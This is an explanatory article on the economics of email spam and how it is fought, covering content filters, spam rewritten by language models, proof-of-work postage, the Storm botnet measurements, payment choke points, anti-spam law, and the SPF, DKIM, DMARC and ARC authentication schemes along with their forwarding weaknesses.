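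Content filters, which were meant to work without knowing who sent a message, therefore came to use the sender's identity as well. Graham's filter had already done this to some extent, because it read the headers and learned which servers his friends' mail came through. A content filter can work without proof of who sent a message, but it makes fewer mistakes if it can also use the sender's history.

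By 2008 these combined filters worked very well on at least some spam. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to the mailing lists Storm used for pharmacy advertisements. About 7 in 100,000 of the advertisements reached the inbox at Gmail, about 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through about 130 in 100,000. These results cover one campaign over a few weeks. Ferrara wrote in 2019 that the large services were approaching nearly perfect detection, but also suspected that much of the best research was secret, partly because publishing it would help spammers.

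### Spam written by language models

Language models make it cheaper to write many different versions of a message. For *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-Modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite spam and ran it through SpamAssassin, a widely used filter with a Bayesian component. SpamAssassin accepted up to 73.7 percent of the rewritten messages, but at most 0.4 percent when they used a dictionary only to replace suspicious words. A model can express the same offer in ordinary words, which give a filter that counts words little evidence that the message is spam.

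Rewriting cost 0.17 cents per message, or $1,700 per million, which is more than twenty times the price Kanich and colleagues gave for sending a million messages in 2008. A spammer could save money by sending each version to thousands of people, but mail services would then see the same text many times and could block it. Models have since become much cheaper, so the cost is now less of an obstacle.

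Researchers at Columbia University, working with the security company Barracuda, estimated that language models had written 51 percent of the spam that Barracuda detected in April 2025, but only about 14 percent of the messages that impersonated a colleague or supplier to obtain money. They found that the machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but were no more urgent. This suggests that spammers were using the models mainly to polish and vary familiar pitches.

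Personal messages may be a larger danger, because they can raise the response rate. Ferrara describes a 2006 Indiana University experiment in which researchers sent fake emails asking for people's login details. They got the details from 16 percent of recipients when the sender was a stranger, and from 72 percent when the email seemed to come from a friend. At such rates, the cost of sending hardly matters. Finding out who someone's friends are and writing a plausible message used to take human work, but a language model can now do much of it.

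Defenders use language models too. In December 2024 Google reported that a language model trained on spam, phishing and malicious software was blocking 20 percent more spam in Gmail. This kind of filter can judge what a message asks for, so rewording the request helps the spammer less. But the filter still has trouble with a request that would be normal if genuine, such as a supplier's notice of a new bank account.

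### Charging the sender in computer time

Filters do not make messages more expensive to send. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making senders spend computer time on each message, after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They chose computer time over money because they did not want friends to pay for every note they sent each other.

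The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle, which they called a pricing function. The puzzle must be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many together must not take much less work than solving them one at a time. One of their examples uses a 1,024-bit prime number *p*. The sender must find a number *y* whose square leaves a given remainder *x* when divided by *p*. The best known methods need on the order of a thousand multiplications to find *y*, but the recipient can check it with one.

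The sender calculates *x* from the message, the time and the recipient's address, so a solution for one recipient doesn't work for another. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, a computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day, which is far more than most people write but very few for a spammer. Dwork and Naor also proposed letting recipients exempt people who often write to them. For wanted bulk mail, such as a call for conference papers, an authority would hold a secret shortcut to the puzzle and sell its use.

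Adam Back invented a similar scheme, Hashcash, without knowing of theirs, and announced it in *[ANNOUNCE] hash cash postage implementation* (Back, 1997). It has no central authority and no shortcut. The version that Back (2002) describes in *Hashcash* works as follows:

1. The sender's computer writes a line containing the recipient's address, the date and a number.
2. It hashes the line. If the first *b* bits of the result are all zero, the line is a valid stamp. If not, the computer changes the number and tries again.
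3. The recipient's computer hashes the line once to check the zeros. It also checks the address and the date, and looks the stamp up in a list of those it has already accepted, so that nobody can use a stamp twice.

Each bit of a hash is as likely to be one as zero, so a single try at a stamp with b zero bits succeeds with probability 1/2ᵇ, and the sender needs 2ᵇ tries on average. A stamp with 20 zero bits takes about a million hashes to make and one to check. Every extra bit doubles the sender's work. The time varies with luck. In Back's 1997 example, a 17-bit stamp takes 131,072 tries on average, but his program found one after 57,450, in about eight seconds.

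Back predicted that a filter demanding 20-bit stamps "would put spammers out of business overnight". He later pointed out that an attacker could spend a year making stamps for use on a single day and then flood a system. To prevent this, he suggested including something unpredictable in the stamp, such as that week's winning lottery numbers.

### Laurie and Clayton's calculation

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that people sent 25 billion legitimate emails a day from 260 million computers, or about 100 per computer. About 40 percent of these were mailing list emails, which they exempted from needing a separate puzzle for each subscriber. That left an average of 60 emails per computer per day that would each need a solved puzzle.

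They first considered a spammer who buys his own computers. Each costs about $1 a day to own, power and connect, and he wants to earn another $1 a day from each. Spammers once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per message. At that price he needs to send 2,000 messages a day from each computer, so to stop him, a puzzle has to take at least 86,400 / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds.

The market price in 2004 was much lower, at about 0.005 cents per message, but Laurie and Clayton thought it could rise again if puzzles made spam scarce. They used a response rate of 0.003 percent. At that rate, an advertiser who pays 0.1 cents per message needs a profit of $33.33 on each sale to break even, and some made more. A mortgage lead was worth $50, and some companies sold fake medicines for $59.95 that cost $2.50 to make.

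Laurie and Clayton then considered a spammer who takes over other people's computers, which they thought more realistic. He pays nothing for the machines or the electricity, so a puzzle does not directly add to his costs and only limits how many messages he can send. They assumed that spammers controlled a million computers. To reduce spam to 1 percent of the volume of legitimate mail, the puzzle would have to limit each stolen computer to 250 messages a day.

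| | Spammer buys computers | Spammers control a million stolen ones |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable number of messages per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time needed for each puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin above the average honest computer | 33 times, or 8 times if the spammer buys fast machines | About 4 times |

These margins are small, because many people send far more than average. Laurie and Clayton looked at one day's mail from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that between 0.6 and 1.6 percent sent more than these margins allowed. The problem was worse when they counted by the hour, because a spammer's computer can solve puzzles all night, while many people switch theirs on shortly before writing. The looser hourly limit would have delayed 5 percent of customers, and the stricter one 13 percent. They concluded that no single puzzle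 difficulty would stop spammers without also stopping many honest senders.

### Replies to the calculation

Back (2004) replied in *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that senders need to solve a puzzle only when they write to somebody for the first time. Most mail probably goes between people who already know each other, so the puzzle could then be harder without overburdening honest senders. Dwork and Naor's list of frequent correspondents had the same purpose. Back recognised that recipients would have to show approval, for example by replying, or a spammer could solve one puzzle and then write to them indefinitely. He also admitted that online shops, which write to many new customers, were a problem for the whole approach. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that such exemptions might change the calculations, but objected that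 they introduced "lots of complications".

Liu proposed setting the difficulty of the puzzle by reputation, with hard puzzles for new senders and known spammers and easy ones for senders with a clean record. In a simulation, the puzzles took spammers an average of about 349 seconds per message and honest senders 52 seconds. A computer that needs 52 seconds per message can still send about 1,660 a day. Paul Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, similarly wanted to use existing filters to pick out the messages that should require proof of work.

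Both proposals need a way to recognise spam before they can make it unprofitable. Liu's simulation assumed that filters identified 99 percent of spam correctly and mistook only 1 percent of legitimate mail for it. An operator with such a filter could just throw the spam away. The puzzle would help in doubtful cases, because an honest newcomer could solve it instead of losing the message, but the operator would still need the filter.

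A critique on the website CircleID raised another objection to an earlier version of Liu's scheme. Spammers would look up which infected computers had good reputations and send from those, as they already did to avoid blocklists. The computers' owners would then face the hard puzzles. One reader replied that the machines with the best reputations would be large, well-run mail servers, which are hard to break into. Even if so, many people send their mail through such servers, and an infected home computer can use them as its owner does. The same critique reports that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked computers had made the scheme unusable.

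*Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?*, a 2009 post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, said its writer had still seen no full refutation of Laurie and Clayton. Hashcash survived for a while in a more modest role that Back had recommended, in which stamps helped legitimate mail get past filters but were not required of everyone. For some years SpamAssassin treated a valid stamp as a sign that a message was not spam, but its developers removed the feature in 2019.

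### What a spam campaign earned

Everyone in this argument had to guess the response rate, because spammers did not publish their accounts. Kanich and colleagues measured it by secretly joining the Storm botnet. Its operators sent orders through master servers. Infected computers called proxies passed these orders to other infected computers, called workers, which sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which became proxies, and altered the orders passing through them so that the spam linked to websites they controlled.

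One site was a close copy of the pharmacy that Storm normally advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but they got an error page when they tried to pay. The researchers counted each attempt as a sale and collected no names or card numbers. They argued that the experiment was ethical because the workers would have sent the same spam anyway, and people who clicked reached a harmless site instead.

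The pharmacy campaign ran from 21 March to 15 April 2008:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that workers tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site by people | 10,522 | 0.00303% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.0000081% |

This is one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 baskets came to just over $2,700, according to a report on CircleID. The researchers could not check whether the buyers' cards would have worked, so real sales might have been lower.

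With these figures, the formula gives the following for a million messages:

- Response rate × value of a response = 0.081 sales × about $97 = about $7.80
- Retail price of sending = up to $80
- Profit = a loss of about $72

The spammer's share would have been smaller still, since pharmacies usually paid 40 to 50 percent commission. Nobody could have profited from this campaign by hiring a botnet at that price. Storm's owners kept running it, so their own costs were probably far below the retail price, or they earned money in some other way. The people who controlled the botnet may also have been selling the drugs.

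Total sales could still be worthwhile. Slides on the *Spamalytics* study put the sample at roughly 1.5 percent of Storm's output, and Computer Crime Research Center estimates the whole botnet's drug sales at about $3.5 million a year. That estimate seems to assume that Storm advertised every day at the same rate as on the 19 days when the campaign was active. Averaging the same sales over all 26 days of the experiment suggests about $2.5 million a year.

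Spam could also be worth sending without producing a sale. In two other campaigns, Storm sent fake electronic postcards to trick people into installing its software. The researchers substituted a harmless program, and 541 people ran it. The success rate was roughly 50 to 70 times that of the pharmacy campaign, and each success would normally have given Storm another computer from which to send spam, lowering the cost of later campaigns.

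The measured response rate was about 370 times lower than the one Laurie and Clayton had assumed in their argument about puzzles. A spammer who earns $7.80 per million messages and rents or buys a computer for $1 a day has to send nearly 130,000 messages a day to cover its cost. A puzzle lasting less than a second per message would stop him, and honest senders would hardly notice it. But Laurie and Clayton's calculation for stolen computers, which Storm used, still holds because it did not depend on the response rate.

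Real postage looks effective on the same figures. Back had mentioned a charge of one cent per message, or $10,000 per million. Even a thousandth of a cent would have exceeded the pharmacy campaign's revenue. However, a program on a hijacked computer could spend the owner's postage, so the victim would pay unless the system also stopped unusual spending. According to Laurie and Clayton, almost nobody wanted to charge real money except people hoping for a handling fee.

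### Cutting off the payments

The remaining term is the value of a response. A spammer earns nothing from a willing customer who cannot pay. To accept cards, a shop needs an account with a bank in a network such as Visa or Mastercard, and banks are much harder to replace than domains or infected computers.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) traced how the shops advertised in spam took payment. They collected three months of spam, followed its links, and made more than a hundred purchases. The card payments showed which bank served each shop. Only a few banks processed the payments for 95 percent of the drugs, software and copies of luxury goods that the spam advertised. The shops used many domains and web hosts, and could replace either cheaply. Replacing a bank account took longer, cost more and required a bank willing to take the risk.

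Owners of the copied brands then began to exploit this weakness by making test purchases, identifying the banks and complaining to the card networks, which could fine a bank that served illegal sellers. *Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) followed the results over about two years. Banks closed sellers' accounts, and some sellers went out of business or lost much of their income. One complained on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Others found new banks and began screening customers to refuse test purchases, but the screening also turned away some real buyers.

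This approach does not depend on who sent the spam, and it needs only a few companies to cooperate. It works best when the spammer sells something and the buyer pays by card. It does little against spam that steals passwords or spreads malicious software. It also fails against stock spam, in which the sender buys a little-traded share, praises it to millions of people and sells when the price rises. The victims buy the shares through ordinary stockbrokers, so the spammer never takes a payment from them.

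### Law as one more cost

A law against spam raises the expected cost of sending it by the probability of punishment times the size of the penalty, so heavy fines have little effect if spammers expect to escape them. Ferrara considers law ineffective on its own because spammers can move to countries with weaker rules, but he says it helps when combined with technical defences. Spammers who use hijacked computers and false names are also hard to find.

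The main anti-spam law in the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, allows companies to send advertisements without consent if they give truthful header information and a postal address, and stop when the recipient asks. In *CAN SPAM Act*, Kigerl (2009) compared spam from before and after the law and found no observable effect on the amount. This fits the formula, because the companies most likely to obey could easily afford to comply, and those most likely to disobey had little fear of being caught.

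Law can still help indirectly. Graham once thought it naive to expect stricter laws to reduce spam, but he noticed that the more respectable spammers felt obliged to explain why their message was not spam and how to unsubscribe. His filter learned to recognise that wording, so the law lowered their response rate even if they sent no fewer messages.

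## Did verified senders mean less abuse?

The CAN-SPAM Act requires truthful sender information, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC let machines check part of it. People who think identity matters most expect abuse to fall once senders can no longer use each other's names, while those who think operators or economics matter more expect abusers to continue under names of their own.

Spammers have used their real names before. In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the Digital Equipment Corporation, emailed several hundred users of the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, to invite them to see the company's new computers. He put his name on the message, which many people call the first spam. Canter and Siegel did not hide who they were in 1994 either. Dave Crocker, who co-wrote the DKIM standard, argues in *Why is there (still) spam...?* (Crocker, 2025) that the early network had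 less abuse because a small, closed community could more easily hold its members to account.

So a false name is necessary for some fraud but not for spam. A thief who wants a bank's customers to type in their passwords, for example, has to look like the bank. Authentication may therefore affect some kinds of abuse more than others, and its effect also depends on how many domains use it.

### How many domains are protected

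Hu and Wang (2018), in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, scanned the domains of the million most popular websites in January 2018. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, ran a similar scan in July 2026 using a different list of popular sites. EasyDMARC (2026), a company that sells DMARC services, examined the top 1.8 million domains. DMARCguard cites a count of less popular domains by the security company Red Sift. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined a single industry.

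In the table, a domain enforces DMARC if its record asks receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

| Domains examined | Publish a DMARC record | Enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Top million, January 2018 | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Top million, July 2026 | 45.8% | 21.5% |
| Top 1.8 million, early 2026 | 52.1% | 22.9% |
| 73.3 million domains of all kinds | 14.9% | 2.5% (reject only) |
| 129 French maritime organisations, March 2026 | 71% | 40% |

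DMARC enforcement among popular domains has grown about twentyfold since 2018, but nearly four in five still don't enforce it. The most common record in Berezin's data, found on 58,064 domains, is `v=DMARC1; p=none;`. It gives no address for reports, so the domain's owner doesn't receive any. One reader of Berezin's article, who runs two mail servers for his family, said he had not gone further because he already had trouble getting mail into Gmail and Hotmail, feared that a stricter policy would make this worse, and had no time to process the reports.

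Organisations can adopt DMARC much faster when someone requires it. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC with a reject policy within a year. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), the share of agencies with DMARC rose from about 14 percent to over 91 percent in eighteen months.

Counts of messages look better than counts of domains, probably because the largest senders are the most likely to have set up authentication. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses data from Cloudflare, which scans other organisations' incoming mail. Between July and September 2026, 89.3 percent of the scanned messages passed DMARC, and only 5.3 percent came from domains with no policy. But Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* reports another Cloudflare analysis, in which 46 percent of 450 million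 emails failed. The two samples presumably contain different kinds of mail, and neither gives a pass rate for email as a whole. The count of domains matters more to a forger, since he can pick an unprotected one.

Some SPF records also allow too many addresses to protect anyone. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 56.5 percent of 12 million domains, but 34.7 percent allowed mail from more than 100,000 addresses. *Split Alignment* (Hamza, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) found exploitable records on 528,000 subdomains. Most of these records listed addresses at cloud companies, where an attacker could rent a machine and send mail that passed SPF.

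Relaxed alignment makes this worse, because a forger who can pass SPF on one forgotten subdomain can pass DMARC in the name of the whole organisation. About 79,000 of the 3.2 million organisations in the study had this weakness. Compromised DKIM keys turned up on only 11 subdomains. Hamza and colleagues recommend strict alignment and moving the working SPF record to a separate subdomain, so that only a DKIM signature can produce a DMARC pass.

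### The bulk-sender rules of 2024 and 2025

Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, make unsubscribing easy and avoid sending unwanted mail, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time. A timeline from the security company Proofpoint shows that Microsoft began enforcing its own on 5 May 2025. All three companies ask for a DMARC record but accept `p=none`. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* explains that many bulk senders had configured their systems badly, which let attackers hide among them.

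Google later reported that Gmail users were receiving 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages, and that senders had sent 265 billion fewer in 2024. Both figures appear in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells DMARC services. An earlier Gmail rule requiring some form of authentication had already cut unauthenticated messages by 75 percent, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

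These figures show that senders complied, but they do not measure abuse. The number of unauthenticated messages falls whether an honest shop starts signing its newsletter or a spammer starts signing spam, and in neither case does anyone get less spam. The drop, about 0.7 billion messages a day, is also small compared with the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day that Google said Gmail was blocking when it announced the rules. Even if all the missing messages had been spam, they would have equalled only about 5 percent of that number.

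Google also changed several things at once, so if Gmail users did see less spam after February 2024, easier unsubscribing might explain it just as well as authentication. The rules also did little to get domains to enforce DMARC. Berezin sees a jump in the number of domains that publish DMARC after the rules took effect, but many owners did only the minimum. In the thirty days before his July 2026 count, the share of DMARC domains that enforced their policy fell by 0.44 percentage points.

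Cloudflare's figures make it possible to compare authentication and abuse in the same stream of mail:

| Share of scanned messages | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed DMARC | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Classified as spam | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| Classified as malicious | 5.4% | 10.7% |

Malicious mail doubled while authentication improved slightly. A rise of two points in authentication could hardly have had much effect, so the increase in malicious mail doesn't show that authentication failed. Cloudflare's customers or classification methods may also have changed, and some mail may have moved from one category to the other. Recent figures are also unstable. TechnologyChecker first published a malicious share of 19.0 percent for June 2026, but the share was 9.7 percent in Cloudflare's later data.

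Stricter checks also hurt some honest senders. Hager and Petrlic (2026) studied messages that receivers refused even though the senders had authenticated them correctly. They traced the errors to faults in the DNS.

### Tests with forged mail

Traffic figures reflect many causes, but an experimenter can send forged messages and see where they arrive. Hu and Wang opened accounts at 35 popular mail services and sent each one 1,500 forged messages in December 2017 and January 2018. They forged addresses at thirty real domains. Ten domains had no authentication records, ten had records without a request to act on failures, and ten had records with a request to reject messages that failed. Hu and Wang made most of the messages harmless so that content filters would not affect the result, but one in five used the text of a real phishing email.

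Thirty-four of the 35 services delivered at least one forgery to the inbox. The exception, Hotmail, still delivered a forgery when the false sender was already one of the recipient's contacts, but it added a warning. The next table shows how many forgeries reached the inbox.

| Forged domain | All 35 services | Gmail | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 60.5% | 93% | 52% |
| Records, but no request to act | 47.3% | 66% | 52% |
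| Records and a request to reject | 28.4% | 0% | 0% |

Sixteen services checked SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and ten of them delivered no forgeries of domains whose owners asked for forged mail to be rejected. Authentication therefore worked well when the owner made this request and the recipient's service complied. But in 2018, only 0.6 percent of the top million domains asked for rejection. Some services also did not act on their own checks. Juno, for example, looked up SPF and DKIM records and then delivered every forgery.

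Hu and Wang suggest that services put delivery first because users leave if they lose legitimate mail. A service that is unsure about a message can deliver it with a warning, but only nine of the 35 ever showed one. Twenty-five made some forgeries more convincing by adding the real contact's photograph, details or past messages. The Czech service Seznam put a green tick and the words "trusted address" beside a forged sender.

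To test whether warnings help, Hu and Wang recruited 488 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for what looked like a survey of email habits. Ten days later, they sent a fake message from the website's support address to participants whose mail programs could report that the message had been opened. Half of the participants were in a group whose message included a warning that the service could not verify the sender.

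Of the 94 people who opened the message without a warning, 46 (48.9 percent) clicked the link. Of the 86 who opened it with the warning, 32 (37.2 percent) clicked. If the warning had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time, so the experiment does not establish that the warning helped. Even if it did help, more than a third of the people who opened the message with the warning still clicked, so leaving the decision to readers protects them much less than refusing the message.

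Hamza and colleagues ran a newer test on 15 services, mainly to check that their recommended settings worked. All their forgeries used domains whose owners had asked for forged mail to be rejected, so the results can be compared only with the last row of the table. None of the 15 services delivered ordinary forgeries of an organisation's main domain to the inbox. Sapo, Zoho and Mail.com, which had delivered between 17 and 31 percent of such forgeries in 2018, now rejected them or sent them to the spam folder.

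In harder tests, which used subdomains, forgeries reached the inbox at Proton Mail, Naver and Tuta, and all three fixed the faults. Seznam let some forgeries that should have failed DMARC pass, though it put them in the spam folder. It told the researchers that it did this deliberately to improve delivery.

Mail services have evidently become better at refusing forgeries when a domain's owner asks them to. The newer test does not show what they do with forgeries of the many domains that still publish `p=none`.

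### What abusers did instead

A phisher who cannot use a bank's address can still imitate the bank from another one. *PiMRef* (2025) reports that only 10 percent of the messages in PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, forged the sender's address. The rest claimed a false identity in the display name or the text. Phishers may have little need for forged addresses, or mail servers may have refused most of the forgeries before anyone could collect them. In the second case, authentication would be part of the reason the figure is so low.

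*Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) notes that a phisher who controls a domain can write anything before the @ sign, which allows addresses such as `service.northbank@parcel-offers.example`. New domains also seem to be becoming more common in attacks. In July 2026, a recently registered domain was one of the warning signs on 43 percent of the mail Cloudflare flagged, up from 26 percent a year earlier, although the 2026 figure was provisional.

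Attackers can also send messages from a trusted domain without forging it. Cloudflare (2026) describes attackers who use well-known cloud services to make their activity look like ordinary business. If an attacker shares a document through such a service, the notification comes from the service's real domain. Blocking that domain would stop everyone else's notifications too.

Hijacked accounts are harder to defend against, because both the domain and the mailbox are genuine. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) analysed 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations and found hundreds of phishing messages from hijacked accounts. The recipients had reason to trust the sender, and the intruder could read the mailbox to learn what to write about. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020)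 describes how an intruder can use one account to attack other employees and reach more of the organisation's data.

Ho and colleagues also built a detector for such messages that raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails, so defenders have some protection against hijacked accounts. But the detector had to examine the messages themselves, because verifying the domain could not distinguish an intruder from the employee whose account was hijacked.

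The most expensive result is business email compromise, in which a thief poses as an executive or supplier to divert a payment. DMARCguard cites FBI figures for 2025 of 24,768 complaints and losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. With that much money at stake, a thief has reason to register a convincing domain or spend weeks inside a supplier's mailbox waiting for a large invoice. The FBI's total combines losses from forged addresses, lookalike domains and hijacked accounts, so we can't tell from it how much DMARC could have prevented.

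### What would settle the question

The tests with forged mail are good evidence that authentication reduces forgery of a domain's exact name when the domain's owner asks for forgeries to be rejected and the recipient's service complies. The traffic figures do not show that it reduced spam from people who use their own domains. Those who put identity first could plausibly reply that verified names improve filters by making reputations more reliable, but Google's figures do not measure this.

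The evidence that authentication pushed phishers towards lookalike domains and hijacked accounts is inconclusive. Phishers used both methods before many domains enforced DMARC, and that use might have grown anyway. To show that authentication caused the shift, researchers would have to track attacks on the same organisations as forgery became harder.

A large mail provider could test whether authentication reduces abuse, because it sees the messages it refuses as well as those it delivers. It could choose organisations that changed from `p=none` to `p=reject` and count every attempt to impersonate them before and after, whether by forged address, lookalike domain, display name or hijacked account. Similar organisations that kept `p=none` would provide a comparison. If the other methods increased by as much as forged addresses fell, authentication only moved the abuse to those methods. The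 provider should also measure money lost, since one message from a supplier's real mailbox can do more damage than thousands of crude forgeries. To test the claim about reputation, it could run its filter on the same mail with and without the authentication results and compare the mistakes.

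## Can proof of origin survive relaying?

SPF, DKIM and DMARC work best when the sender's server delivers a message straight to the recipient's, but much email passes through a forwarding account or a mailing list first. Legitimate mail can then fail the checks, which *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate et al., 2023) gives as one reason many domains still publish weak DMARC policies such as `p=none`. To the recipient's server, a mailing list looks much like a forger, because both send mail under the author's From address from a machine the author's domain has not authorised, and both may have changed the text.

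### How an honest message fails

Suppose Ann writes from firm.example to Ben, whose university account forwards everything to his personal account at mailbox.example.

1. The firm's server delivers the message to the university. The firm's SPF record lists that server and the DKIM signature is valid, so the message passes DMARC.
2. The university's server puts Ben's personal address on the envelope, leaves everything else alone and sends the message on.
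3. The server at mailbox.example looks up the SPF record of firm.example. The university's machine is not on it, so SPF fails.
4. The DKIM signature is still valid, because nobody has changed the signed text. The message passes DMARC on DKIM alone.

If the firm did not sign its mail, the message would now fail DMARC. The firm cannot solve this by adding forwarders to its SPF record, because it doesn't know which recipients forward their mail or through which machines. Some forwarders put their own return address on the envelope. SPF then passes, but for the forwarder's domain, which does not match the From field.

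A mailing list causes more trouble. Suppose Ann posts to a gardening list, roses@lists.example. The list's software adds "[Roses]" to the start of the subject and a footer about unsubscribing, then sends a copy to each subscriber with the list's return address. The subject and body no longer match what the firm signed.

| Check at the last server | Forwarded without changes | Sent through the mailing list |
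|---|---|---|
| SPF | Fails | Passes, but for lists.example |
| DKIM signature of firm.example | Valid | Broken |
| DMARC for firm.example | Passes | Fails |

FidoNet had forbidden operators to alter mail in transit, but mailing lists had been adding tags and footers for years before DMARC existed.

### Yahoo and the rewritten From field

Until 2014, most domains that published `p=reject` belonged to companies that emailed their customers directly. In April of that year, Yahoo published it for yahoo.com, the domain of its users' personal addresses, after spammers forged those addresses in messages to the users' contacts. AOL did the same later that month.

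When a Yahoo user posted to a mailing list, the copies failed DMARC, and mail services that followed Yahoo's request refused them. The list received an error notice for each refused copy. Mailing-list software commonly removes subscribers after several such notices, so subscribers at other services could lose their subscriptions because a Yahoo user had posted.

Many lists responded by changing the From field:

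```
Before:  From: Ann <ann@firm.example>
After:   From: Ann via Roses <roses@lists.example>
```

The list can sign this version with its own key, so the message passes DMARC for lists.example. Some lists do this only for authors whose domains have a strict policy. But subscribers no longer see Ann's address where they expect it, and a reply meant for her may go to the whole list. Liu and colleagues found that most large email providers did not rewrite the From field when forwarding, because their users wanted to see who had written to them.

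Rewriting also means that a pass shows only that the list sent the message, so the recipient's server has to rely on the list to have checked that Ann wrote it. FidoNet treated mail from its gateways in much the same way. If the list does not check, a forger can post in Ann's name and the list will send out the forgery with a valid signature.

### Forged mail that passes after forwarding

Liu and colleagues tested how 16 email providers and four mailing-list services forwarded mail. They sent genuine and forged messages through every service to their own accounts at all 16 providers. They counted an attack as successful if a forgery reached the inbox without a warning.

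One weakness came from shared servers. The US State Department used Microsoft's Outlook service, so its SPF record authorised Outlook's servers, which also sent mail for personal accounts. Outlook stopped personal users from writing state.gov in the From field of their own messages, but a personal account could receive a forged message from outside and forward it. Outlook then changed the return address to match the From field, so the forgery passed SPF and DMARC, even though the State Department had published `p=reject`.

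Six providers had this weakness, which exposed more than 12 percent of the 100,000 most popular domains and 32 percent of domains ending in .gov. Ten of the 16 providers let users forward mail to any address without asking its owner to confirm, so a forger could choose the victim.

Gmail and Outlook also applied looser checks to mail forwarded by well-known providers, because honest forwarded mail often fails the usual ones. But forgers could open accounts at those providers too. If an organisation published `p=none` and ran a mailing list under its own domain, a forger could also post to the list in an employee's name, and the list's copies would pass DMARC. Phishers had used this method at the researchers' own institution, which partly prompted the study.

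The researchers reported the faults to the providers, with mixed results by the time they published:

- Gmail and Hushmail fixed the problems.
- Microsoft began rejecting forgeries of domains with `p=reject`, which was a partial fix.
- Apple's iCloud stopped forwarding mail that failed DMARC, except for domains with `p=none`.
- Gaggle, a mailing-list service that had not enforced DMARC at all, said it would start.
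- Mail2World added spam filters but remained vulnerable.
- Runbox did not consider the faults vulnerabilities and relied on monitoring accounts after complaints.

Liu and colleagues recommend that providers refuse to forward forged mail or ask the destination's owner to confirm the forwarding. Only the forwarder can make either change, not the recipient's provider, and the forwarder's own customers may not notice any harm if it doesn't.

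### ARC: signing what a relay had checked

J. Trent Adams of Proofpoint recalled that the DMARC group left forwarding out of the 2015 document so that they could publish it, in an email quoted in *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment* (Brotman, 2026). Forwarding became the subject of a separate experiment, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which was first drafted in 2015 and published as an experimental specification in 2019.

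The idea was that a relay could check a message before changing it and sign a statement of the result. With Ann's post, ARC works as follows:

1. The list's server receives the post and finds that it passes DMARC for firm.example. It writes this result in a field called ARC-Authentication-Results.
2. It adds the subject tag and footer, then signs the changed message in an ARC-Message-Signature field.
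3. It signs the ARC fields themselves, including any from earlier relays, in an ARC-Seal field. Nobody can then alter this record without breaking the seal.
4. Ben's university finds that the message fails DMARC but has a valid ARC chain. If it trusts the list, it can accept the list's statement that the message passed on arrival.

The condition in the last step was the main difficulty. A forger can also run a relay, falsely state that a message from North Bank passed DMARC, and sign that statement with a working key, so that every signature in the chain is valid.

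Receivers therefore had to know which relays to believe. Adams and Levine (2026) report in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* that attempts to build an internet-wide reputation system for relays failed during the ten-year experiment, and they know of no plan for another. There may be thousands of relays to assess, and they keep changing. Receivers instead used allow lists of relays whose statements they accepted. When Liu and colleagues tested mail services, Gmail accepted ARC results only from Fastmail, Pobox and itself. A small gardening mailing list would have had to persuade each large mail service to add it to its allow list.

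Receivers also could not learn from ARC what a relay had changed. The chain would have been valid whether a list had added a footer or replaced the whole message with an advertisement. Software mistakes were a further risk. Zoho misread ARC fields, which let forgeries of any domain reach its users' inboxes until it fixed the fault.

Adams and Levine sum up the main lesson in a heading, "Signatures Are Not Trust". They propose marking ARC as historic and advise against new deployments between organisations. ARC was useful within single organisations, whose operators already trusted their own machines and only wanted to detect unexpected changes between them.

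Some members of the mailing list questioned whether the ARC experiment had failed. Seth Blank (2026), one of ARC's authors, wrote in January that he had seen evidence of strong adoption by Google and Microsoft, which found it valuable. He wanted to see their data before ARC was retired, and thought it should remain until something like DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM, replaced it. Two days later, after hearing from two of DKIM2's designers and others, he was more comfortable with retiring it sooner. Douglas Foster objected that nobody had systematically collected data on ARC's uses and failures.

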